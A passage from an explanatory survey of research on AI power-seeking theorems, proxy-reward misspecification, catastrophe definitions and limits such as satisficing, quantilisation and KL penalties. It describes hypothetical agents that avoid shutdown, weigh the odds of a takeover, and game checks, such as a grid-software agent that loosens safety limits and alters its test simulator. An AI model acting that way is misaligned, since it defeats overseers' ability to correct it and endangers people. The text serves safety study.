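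If defenders of the theorems accept the 97 per cent figure, they must also accept that engineers can solve the problem by telling their AI about Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that the 97 states are much alike and value them similarly, they can no longer rely on counting states. The same objection applies to the original figure of 75 per cent. If the robot valued the kitchen, library and workshop equally, it would have only two distinct options, and only half of the orderings would favour avoiding shutdown.

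Thorstad calls the remaining objection "the motivational inertness of involution", where an involution is the kind of swap used in the proof. A robot that assigns the cupboard a value of 10 will shut itself down, even though most shuffled versions of its goal would keep it running. Those versions would matter if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them, but the theorems don't show that it could.

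Thorstad compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. We can imagine a person with the two values swapped, but that doesn't mean Thorstad narrowly avoided becoming that person. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, three quarters of the possible orderings put a crime at the top, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one.

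### What defenders can answer

Some of these objections are easier to answer if agents don't have to be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability. Roughly, a way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

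In the robot's case, six orderings put the cupboard on top. In each of them, we can swap the cupboard's reward with that of the kitchen, the library or the workshop, and each swap makes the robot stay on. This produces 6 × 3 = 18 different orderings, the same 18 as before. In general, if each setting that leads to shutdown has *n* shuffled versions that don't, and no two of these versions are the same, then at least *n* times as many settings avoid shutdown as lead to it. This improves on the earlier theorems, which guaranteed only an even split.

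The result covers agents that learn by trial and error and even agents that choose outcomes at random, but not an agent that chooses shutdown whatever its settings are.

Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better training methods tend to be more retargetable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, players search a temple for treasure. An early learning system called DQN never leaves the first room under any reward function the paper considers, such as rewards for collecting keys or swords, so changing the reward can't redirect it. A system that explores more of the temple can learn to fetch a key from the first room or a sword from another, depending on which earns more reward. Being able to train a system for many different tasks is also what makes a training method useful.

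This partly answers the objection about shuffled goals. If engineers can change what a system does by changing its reward, the shuffled versions are systems they could build. But it doesn't show that engineers would choose among the versions at random. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. They also say that the link between reward settings and a trained agent's internal goals is speculation.

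A defender can answer the Dreamland objection by pointing to what goals are usually about. The pi calculator gets no digits from counting sheep, so all 97 states are worth the same to it, and it will avoid them as firmly as it avoids the cupboard. The same is true of any agent whose goal concerns the world outside Dreamland. Tarsney's inclusion also helps because it doesn't involve counting states. If an agent that stays on can still bring about everything that would happen if it shut down, shutting down can't be strictly better for a goal about those outcomes. This is a good reply, but it assumes something about the content of the goal, and the theorems were meant to hold without such an assumption.

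The objection about premise shifting is the hardest to answer with mathematics alone. Turner and colleagues' step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources is still a conjecture. A defender could appeal to people's control of the switch and the resources, as in the informal argument, and to the attraction of near-absolute power, but both appeals depend on what the agent wants and can do. Turner has since become critical of some arguments that count possible goals. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticizes a different argument of this kind, about how likely training is to produce an AI that hides its real goals.

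### One trained agent

If engineers know a trained agent's goal, they can predict whether it will avoid shutdown without counting shuffled versions. The pi calculator will avoid shutdown, and a robot that values the cupboard most will walk into it. If they know only that the four rewards are equally likely to fall in any order, they should estimate a 75 per cent chance that the agent will avoid shutdown.

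Engineers will usually have partial knowledge of which rewards training will produce. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions, so not all orderings are equally likely. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that training makes the robot value the cupboard most, and a 10 per cent chance that the rewards fall in random order. A robot with randomly ordered rewards avoids shutdown 75 per cent of the time, so the overall chance is 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5 per cent. The theorems help only with the 0.75, and the 0.1 that reduces the chance from 75 to 7.5 per cent has to come from evidence about training.

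*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly describes the theorems about optimal and retargetable agents as tendencies across possible goals, "not facts about any fixed agent". It adds that a later result about trained agents doesn't remove the difficulty but replaces one idealisation with another, because the result assumes that training gives an agent some goal consistent with its training.

Tarsney's result about interiority applies to a fixed agent. Any expected-utility maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer a position that extends its choices in every direction, whether it wants paperclips or world peace. This holds only if the agent cares solely about final outcomes and gaining the extra power requires no sacrifice or a small enough one. An agent that training has made strongly averse to gaining power could turn it down.

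## Can a precise goal that leaves things out be worse than having no agent?

An agent can harm people without fighting them for control. It will also sacrifice whatever its goal leaves out, as the paperclip factory's agent did when it poisoned the village's stream.

Such an agent could still be worth having. If it triples production and makes the water only slightly worse, people may prefer the new factory to the old one. The agent is worse than having no agent only when it destroys more value than it adds, and several mathematical papers study when that happens. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designer values, with the proxy reward, which the agent optimises in its place.

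### Two goods and a limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

They prove that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, which would improve its score, so the process would not have settled. Russell qualified his warning about omitted variables with "often", but here there are no exceptions, because all the attributes compete for the same resources.

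Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). The true reward is *x* + *y*, neither good can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

so each extra unit of a good costs twice as much as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the designer tells the agent to maximise happiness. The agent cuts beauty to 0, which leaves 2^*x* = 19 and happiness at about 4.25. Whether this is an improvement depends on where people started:

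| Starting point | True reward without the agent | True reward with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness 3, beauty 3 | 6 | 4.25 |
| Happiness 2, beauty 2 | 4 | 4.25 |

The agent and its goal are the same in both rows. The agent does harm in the better world because people there have more beauty to lose.

The damage may not show at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a content recommendation platform with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true reward is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, because diversity is hard to measure and well-being is extremely hard. Suppose the platform starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. As the agent shifts resources, the total rises until all four attributes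 equal 5, for the maximum total of 20. Anyone checking on the agent at that point would be very pleased with it. But the agent continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the true reward eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

Their main theorem says that an agent with an incomplete proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low, provided that some missing attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, the theorem assumes that nobody could keep changing the world in one direction forever without either hitting the resource limit or pushing the true reward below any given level.

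Neth considers this condition both too weak and too strong. It's too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm. The example with two goods meets the condition, yet people who start with 2 of each end up better off, because beauty can't fall below zero. It's too strong because it excludes every true reward with a lowest possible value, although a bad proxy can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. An omission can also be harmless. If the limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5 and the true reward is *x* + 2*y*, an agent that maximises only *y* will choose *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, which is also the best choice for people.

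*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) was accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but the meta-review mentions reviewers' doubts about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

### When the goal includes everything

Listing every attribute would not necessarily solve the problem, because the agent could still weigh them wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients mean more meals and less satisfaction. For every efficient compromise between the two, including the one with the most meals and no satisfaction, some proxy that increases with both attributes ranks that compromise above all others. So an agent that values everything its owner values could still choose the efficient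 compromise that the owner likes least.

Testing the agent's values before deployment might not help either. Cross and colleagues imagine developers who compare the agent's ratings of randomly chosen outcomes with human ratings, and who reject the agent if the two differ too often by more than a small tolerance. When outcomes vary continuously, there is always some proxy that passes this test and gives its highest rating to the worst outcome by human standards. They build one by adding a very narrow spike to the human ratings at the worst outcome. A random test will almost never land on the spike, but an agent with enough optimising power will find it.

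A simpler example has two trains and two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. The agent agrees with people about three of the settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, in which the trains crash. It would pass any test that allowed disagreement about one setting in four.

Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist. They call the one with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the probability of a catastrophic one, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each possible goal. The theorems about power-seeking don't establish this either.

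### Useless policies and dangerous goals

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent to make its goal safe. They study consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes, whatever actions led to them. These objectives are useful because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But they also leave the agent free to use methods that nobody thought to forbid.

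In the model, the true reward gives each outcome a number from −1 to 1. The agent's proxy reward is based on some information that the designer provides about the true reward. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using the idea of an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot whose movements come from an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there. It's useless but harmless, because it lacks the skills to cause a disaster. The best average true reward that an uninformed policy can achieve is called the "contemporary value", which is roughly what people have before they deploy any AI.

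An uninformed reward function also contains no information about the environment or the true reward, but the agent that pursues it knows the environment perfectly. Suppose the robot is now superintelligent and its goal is to make its camera record whatever images an untrained network rates highest. It would do everything in its power to rearrange the world to produce those images, and the result would probably not suit people. The pi calculator is similar, since the formula for pi contains nothing about human values. The "primordial value" is the best average true reward that an agent can achieve by pursuing an uninformed reward function. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be near zero and far below the contemporary value, but they support this with examples rather than a proof.

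They count performance as catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold somewhere between these two values. An agent that deliberately minimised the true reward could do much worse, but they are concerned with indifference rather than malice.

The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, people run the grid as before. If it makes random changes, they would probably cause small problems at most, because even getting a change accepted takes considerable competence. Now suppose a superintelligent agent maximises a score based on how few outages occur and whether the software passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. These changes improve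 its score but increase the risk of an enormous blackout.

The company could forbid both tricks. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to list in advance. An enormous blackout would fall well short of human extinction, but it can count as a catastrophe in the model because the threshold depends on what this designer values.

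### How much a designer would have to say

Theorem 1 in the March paper gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain:

information needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × D(threshold, uninformed level)

The information needed is the number of bits that the proxy reward carries about the true reward. The designer might supply those bits as computer code or as a record of people's choices between pairs of outcomes, but a message of fixed length can't be shorter than this minimum. The uninformed level is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the agent gets when pursuing an uninformed goal. D is a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a threshold *v* and an uninformed level *u*, it is

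D(*v*, *u*) = *v* × log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) × log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))

An outcome's attainability is the probability that an agent with full knowledge of the environment could bring the outcome about if it tried, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. The formula uses the highest attainability of any outcome.

A simplified case shows why attainability matters. Suppose there are 1,000 possible environments, each outcome is attainable in only one of them, and one outcome in 1,000 is good. If the designer knew which environment the agent would face, specifying a good outcome would take about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. But the designer has to set the objective without knowing this, so the objective must specify a good outcome for every environment. At 10 bits for each, that takes about 10,000 bits. Marklund and colleagues compare this to a contingency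 plan that lists alternatives in case the preferred outcome is impossible.

If an objective contains less information than the minimum, the agent's average performance will be below the safety threshold. The average covers all the environments and true rewards that the designer considers possible, so a particular agent might still perform above the threshold. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an objective with enough information is safe.

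### Is the minimum prohibitive?

Marklund and colleagues call the amount of information prohibitive, but this depends on the numbers. With a safety threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed level of 0.001, the divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 bits

If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That's about as much as the plain text of a novel, and nobody would call it prohibitive. Much smaller values are needed to make the minimum impressive:

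| Highest attainability | Uninformed level 0.001 | Uninformed level 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) | 0.5 megabytes | 6 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 0.5 gigabytes | 6 gigabytes |
| 10⁻¹² (one in a trillion) | 0.5 terabytes | 6 terabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 500,000 terabytes | 6 million terabytes |

Lowering the uninformed level from 0.001 to 10⁻³⁰ increases the minimum only about twelvefold, because the level appears inside a logarithm. Attainability has a much larger effect, since dividing it by a thousand multiplies the minimum by a thousand.

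For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, because an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and test logs. The contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of "millions or billions of terabytes". This estimate is hasty because the theorem counts the bits needed to pick out some good outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in 1,000 is good, 10 bits are enough to pick one out, however long the records are. For the divergence alone to reach a terabyte, with the threshold still at 0.5, the uninformed level would need almost five trillion zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit.

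Such a number isn't absurd if outcomes are raw records. Nearly every long string of random characters is gibberish, and the sensible share shrinks rapidly as the strings get longer. Attainability can easily be tiny too. If every complete record includes the results of 60 fair coin tosses that the agent can't influence, the designer can't expect any particular record to be attainable with a probability above 2⁻⁶⁰, or just under 10⁻¹⁸. By this reckoning, the table's bottom row is realistic and may even be too generous.

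But people don't care how the coins land, and a short rule can separate most sensible text from gibberish. The numbers are prohibitive only when the model treats every record as a separate case, and designers don't need to set it up that way.

### Learning from one outcome about another

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. A designer who learns that one blackout is terrible therefore learns nothing about a blackout that starts a second later, and would have to judge each outcome separately. People don't learn values this way, and neither do neural networks, which are useful largely because they can generalise from examples.

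Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and relax the assumption in Theorem 2, which sorts outcomes into groups that the agent knows in advance. All the outcomes in a group have the same true reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same except that it uses the attainability of the most attainable group. Records that differ only in how the coins land now belong to one group, so the coin tosses no longer lower its attainability.

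Marklund and colleagues still expect the minimum to be huge. They consider an environment without chance events and assume that similar outcomes are equally attainable, so the agent can bring about either every outcome in a group or none. A group is then no more attainable than any of its members, so if single outcomes have an attainability of one in a billion, groups do too.

The assumption is reasonable for differences the agent controls, such as whether it runs a test at noon or a minute later, but it fails for differences the agent doesn't control. In a world without chance, the coins will fall in one way, which the designer can't predict. Only records with those results are attainable, although people value the others just as much. Real environments contain many such irrelevant details, including the exact wording of every request the coding agent will receive, so groups of outcomes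 could be far more attainable than single outcomes.

A capable agent could make a grid run reliably in most environments. If "the grid runs reliably" were a single group with an attainability close to 1, the minimum would fall to about 4 bits. But that group is too broad, because everything in it would need the same true reward, and the grid might run reliably either because engineers maintain it well or because the agent has cut off every hospital that strained it. To separate such cases, the designer needs narrower groups, which are harder to attain. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work. Until someone studies them, we can't tell from the theorems whether a safe objective would take megabytes or millions of terabytes.

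Both theorems also assume that the rewards all come from the same probability distribution, so before the designer supplies any information, no outcome or group looks better than any other. This excludes a seemingly easy option that many designers would like, which is to name an outcome they already expect to be good and attainable, such as leaving the grid as it is. That may be harder to specify than it sounds, since the agent would need to know which changes matter. But the theorems don't show that it's hard, because they assume that no such option exists.

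### Agents that have stopped learning

Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development. They are more cautious about the systems themselves. Developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop before it has fully optimised its reward, and deploy it with its parameters (the numbers that encode what it has learned) frozen. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is "not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective" when people use it.

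The agent in the theorems finds the best possible policy for its proxy reward in the environment it actually faces. A frozen system instead acts on what it learned during training. A frozen coding agent that took over the grid might alter the simulator if similar tricks had earned reward in training, or if it had learned to plan towards a high score. If it had learned neither, it might never try this, even if doing so would greatly improve its score. Some researchers worry that frozen systems could still behave as if they were optimising an objective, and Marklund and colleagues want future work to establish when such systems are safe.

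The theorems also apply only when the designer never updates the objective and the agent's capabilities have no limit. A further theorem in the paper shows that a suitably limited agent can do better than an uninformed policy. The result is therefore a warning about combining a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, too little information about what people value, and an agent that optimises extremely well, as the pi calculator example does by design.

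### A scale for catastrophe

The March paper let the designer choose a safety threshold between the two reference values. In November, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposed a scale instead. An agent can be very helpful even if it falls short of the best possible agent, which is a common comparison. Comparing it with the worst possible agent isn't much better, because that agent would be malicious. People who cut down a rainforest can be disastrous for the animals without intending harm, and the animals would be even worse off if people set out to torture them.

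The new scale runs between two other values. The baseline value is the true reward that people can expect if they never deploy the agent and life continues as before. The orthogonal value is the expected true reward of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people value. To make this exact, Marklund and colleagues consider random sequences of states that are independent of the true reward, and choose the one whose probabilities the shortest computer program can describe. For any number η (the Greek letter eta) from 0 to 1, an agent's performance is η-catastrophic if

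performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

At η = 0, the agent is no better than having no agent, and at η = 1 it has wiped out the whole difference between the world people would have had without it and one unrelated to their wishes. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than the baseline, so its performance counts as catastrophic only when η is very close to zero.

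"Orthogonal" here has nothing to do with the orthogonality thesis. The orthogonal value describes a world and involves no agent at all.

Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid. One random square is the best and another is the worst, and the true reward depends on the distance to each. Past human effort has brought the world close to the best square. Without an agent, people move it one step closer four times out of five and otherwise leave it where it is. The discount rate is 0.9. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the further progress people would make. The orthogonal value is 0, because a path that ignores both squares is as likely to pass near one as the other.

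An agent that scored 3.9 in this world would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic. An agent that only kept the world at its starting point would score 4.1, which is 47 per cent of the way down the scale, because the definition counts lost progress as well as destruction. Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would intuitively call any path through this grid a catastrophe.

They use the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks, to show why the full drop would be catastrophic. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A very short program can describe filling every cell at random, and the result almost certainly contains no buildings or parks. A world of nothing but air is also easy to describe. Describing a pleasant city would take a longer program, and so would describing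 the designer's worst nightmare, such as a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. The orthogonal value is therefore far below the baseline but well above the worst case. If the same reasoning holds for the real world, values of η near 1 correspond to losses on the scale of extinction, since a random arrangement of the Earth's atoms would contain no people.

The result could depend on the choice of programming language, because someone could in principle invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description. Marklund and colleagues dismiss such languages as pathological, but they leave open whether a deeper reason explains why simple worlds are rarely desirable.

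Cross and colleagues also use the term "η-catastrophic", but their η is an absolute level of human value rather than a position between two reference points. So an agent could be catastrophic by their definition and still leave people better off than they would be without it.

The November paper also criticises an early version of the March paper, which defined the lower reference value by what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. It calls that definition problematic because it isn't obvious what such an agent would do in a given environment. The new definition leaves open whether an agent with an arbitrary goal would be catastrophic, and researchers have to answer that question for each kind of environment. The March theorems remain valid as mathematics, but their uninformed level still depends on what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would do.

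Both reference values also depend on the preferences of the agent's designer. If a designer wanted to rule the world and built an agent that made this happen, the agent would perform well above the baseline and would not count as catastrophic for any value of η.

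## Would a limited goal be safe?

The paperclip maximiser and the pi calculator can never finish their work, so more resources always help them. A goal with an end point seems safer. No factory needs infinitely many paperclips, so its owner could tell the machine to make a million.

### One million paperclips

Bostrom considered such an order in *Superintelligence* and concluded that the agent might never stop. Suppose it gets one point if it has made a million paperclips and nothing otherwise. It makes them, counts them and is 99.9999 per cent sure that the count is right. A faulty sensor or a corrupted memory could still have misled it, and another count would halve the remaining doubt:

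- Stop: 0.999999
- Count again: 0.9999995

Counting again is better by only half a millionth of a point, but the agent cares about nothing else, so no other goal outweighs that gain. After ten more counts the doubt is about one in a billion, and an eleventh would still help. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom gave the same argument for an agent that wants only 32 paperclips.

The agent will eventually run out of easy checks, such as recounting the paperclips. It could then become slightly more certain of having met its target by getting better sensors, adding computers to look for errors in its reasoning, or posting guards to stop anyone from taking a paperclip. A person who has filled an order stops counting because they want to go home, but the agent wants nothing else, so the small size of its target doesn't limit the effort it will spend on being sure.

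### Costs, deadlines and thresholds

The simplest repair is to penalize each extra count. If the penalty is a ten-millionth of a point, the first three extra counts are worth 5, 2.5 and 1.25 ten-millionths and the fourth only 0.625, so the agent stops after three. But the penalties have to cover everything people care about. If the designer penalizes the use of steel and electricity but forgets the stream, the agent will use the stream.

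A deadline also helps. If only the number of paperclips at midnight on Friday matters, the agent has no reason to count them on Saturday, though a capable enough agent could still do a great deal of damage before the deadline. The wording of the goal matters too. Gallow's superintelligence, which has to deliver milk as soon as possible, has no time to seek power before delivering it, but has unlimited time afterwards to check that the milk arrived.

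The designer could also tell the agent that a 99.9 per cent chance of success is good enough. An agent that accepts any option above some threshold is called a satisficer. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this probably would not end the checking, because the agent could never be fully certain that its chance of success had reached 99.9 per cent. The designer can avoid this problem by applying the threshold to the agent's current estimate, whether or not the estimate is right.

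A more serious problem is that a satisficer may choose a terrible plan. Suppose running the machine for a week has a 99.95 per cent chance of success, and seizing every metalworks in the country has a 99.9999 per cent chance. A maximiser would choose the second plan, but a satisficer could choose either, perhaps whichever it thought of first. A satisficer could also build a maximiser to do the job.

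A goal with diminishing returns is a softer limit. The pi calculator could compute 100 quadrillion digits by cooperating or 10,000 quadrillion by taking over, so it would rebel if its chance of success was above 1 per cent. If its utility were the square root of the number of digits, cooperation would be worth 10 and a successful takeover 100, so it would rebel only if its chance was above 10 per cent. If it were offered 2,000 quadrillion digits for good behavior, the threshold would be about 45 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without diminishing returns. Researchers at Forethought propose AIs that are risk-averse in this way. Such an agent would be easier to bargain with, but it would still rebel if a takeover was nearly certain to work.

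### Choosing at random from ordinary behavior

Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit, called quantilisation, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantiliser chooses in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behavior, such as that of a human factory manager.
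2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Go down the ranking until the actions make up a fraction *q* of ordinary behavior, and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its ordinary probability.

Suppose a manager's plans have a 0.0001 chance of causing a disaster, and *q* is 0.01. Out of a million ordinary plans, 100 are disastrous, and the quantiliser picks at random from the 10,000 that score best. At worst, all 100 disastrous plans are among them, so the chance of disaster is at most 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. A maximiser would pick the top plan every time, and if that plan was disastrous, disaster would be certain. In general, a quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the ordinary level.

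This guarantee holds even if no one knows which plans are disastrous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the choice is very likely safe. But the guarantee is only useful if the ordinary risk is already small. If the manager's plans had a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the limit would be 100 per cent, which is no protection.

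*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee also depends on how the proxy is wrong. It holds if there is a limit on how much the proxy can undervalue an action. Without a limit, ordinary behavior might be acceptable on average only because a few actions have enormous benefits that the proxy misses, and the quantiliser might discard those actions. Imitating ordinary behavior is then the only strategy with any guarantee.

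Carey also tested quantilisers in three simple games with misleading rewards. A car had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for staying to the right, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximised the reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilisers did better by the true measure. But compared with plain imitation, quantilisation clearly helped only the hopping robot. It did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only one that the guarantee covered.

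The risk also grows with the number of decisions an agent makes. If each of 100 independent decisions carries the full 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for a manager making 100 ordinary decisions. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

A quantiliser's safety therefore depends on its base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, classes quantilisation as a retargetable way of making decisions, the kind the later power-seeking theorems cover. Suppose the robot that can shut down in a cupboard or stay in one of three rooms is a quantiliser with *q* = 0.25. If its base distribution gives all four places equal probability, it always gets its favourite and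 avoids shutdown in 75 per cent of the possible preference orderings, just as a maximiser does. If the base distribution gives shutdown a probability of 90 per cent and splits the rest equally among the rooms, the robot avoids shutdown only 20 per cent of the time, averaged over the orderings.

Training a quantiliser is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter. Developers can get the same kind of guarantee without special training by sampling *N* answers from a model and using the one that scores best. Any answer is then at most *N* times as likely as it was when sampling once, so the guarantee weakens as *N* grows. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that this method is open to reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designer didn't want) if the scores are reliable only for typical answers. The paper recommends deducting points from answers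 that are unusual for the model.

### Penalties for changing the world

Bostrom conceded that the paperclip agent might stop if its goal penalised plans whose effects were too wide-ranging. A penalty works better here than it did for the pi calculator, which could earn enough points to make a fixed deduction irrelevant. The agent with the order for a million paperclips can never earn more than one point, so if its designer deducts two points for any large effect on the world, no plan certain to have one is worthwhile. Another count that gains the agent half a millionth of a point would justify at most a one-in-four-million risk of a large effect.

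It is hard to define a large effect. If the agent compares the world with what would have happened if it had done nothing, curing a common disease is an enormous effect. The agent might refuse to do it, or cure the patients and then undo some of the consequences. Turner's penalty instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. This targets power more directly, because taking over a power station would greatly change what the agent could do. But the penalty still depends on which goals are in the set, and an action can be terrible for people without changing the agent's abilities much.

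### Scoring actions instead of outcomes

A designer could also stop scoring outcomes. Marklund and colleagues contrast consequentialist objectives with deontological ones, which score the agent's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do. The agent in charge of the electricity grid could lose points for editing the simulator, even if few outages followed, so it would have no reason to look for a clever edit. But the designer has to recognise every form of the forbidden action, including a change to another file that the simulator reads. The designer also can't reward results that nobody yet knows how to achieve.

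One compromise is to train an agent over a short horizon while letting an overseer judge its steps with the distant future in mind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, including any that set up a cheat. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, instead rewards each step for its immediate results and for the overseer's approval. What actually happens later never affects the reward for that step. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent writes software tests and then the code that has to pass them. Ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to write easy tests, which short-horizon training with approval removes by giving the test-writing step no credit for the later success.

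The method prevented cheating of this kind in agents built on language models. It doesn't help when an agent can cheat in a single step, or when the overseer approves of something harmful. An agent will also miss good strategies if the overseer can't see their point. Even so, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more hopeful about shorter horizons than about making agents optimise less strongly in general. It expects weaker optimisation to have a "significant performance cost", because it weakens the agent's planning for every task, safe or not.

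### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues' March paper contains a more encouraging result about general limits. Their earlier theorems concern an agent that optimises a proxy without restraint. In Theorem 3, the agent has to stay close to a default, which is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. It maximises

λ × average proxy reward − divergence from the default

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the optimisation pressure and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure, or KL for short. With λ at zero, the agent follows the default. As λ grows, the proxy counts for more.

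Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy can be useful however little information it contains about what people value. For any limit on that information, there is a proxy within the limit and a level of pressure at which the agent does better on average than people would without the agent. The only important condition is that some of the default policies might turn out better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law, because the pressure has to be just right.

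Suppose half the default policies have a true reward of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0, and nearly all the rest have a true reward of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. One in a million exploits a flaw in the proxy, with a true reward of −1 and a proxy reward of 10. The agent's best strategy is to multiply each policy's default probability by *e* to the power of (λ × proxy reward) and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

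| Pressure λ | Chance of the exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.99 |

Moderate pressure does better than the default, but doubling it from 1 to 2 is ruinous. The theorem establishes only that a good level exists. A designer can't use it to find that level or to predict how large the improvement will be. Even at a pressure of 1, where the agent does better than the default on average, it uses the exploit more than one time in a hundred, which nobody should accept if the exploit meant human extinction.

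### When staying close to a default fails

Developers already use this kind of limit. When they train a language model to earn reward, they often penalise its KL divergence from an earlier version. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the proxy reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve.

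Suppose an agent finds answers that the proxy overrates by *t* points and gives them with probability 10/*t*. This always raises its average proxy reward by 10 points. The divergence it has to pay for depends on how rare such answers were to begin with. The table compares a light tail, where their default probability is *e* to the power of −*t*, with a heavy one, where it is *e* to the power of −√*t*:

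| Size of the error, *t* | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.26 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 977 |

With light tails, the 10 points require about the same KL divergence however extreme the error is. With heavy tails, the required divergence falls towards zero, so even a very strict KL limit allows the exploit. The agent in the bottom row uses it only once in 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the default, so people gain nothing from its enormous proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic", a much milder use of the word than is usual in this debate. The outcome would be worse if a single exploit could do irreversible harm.

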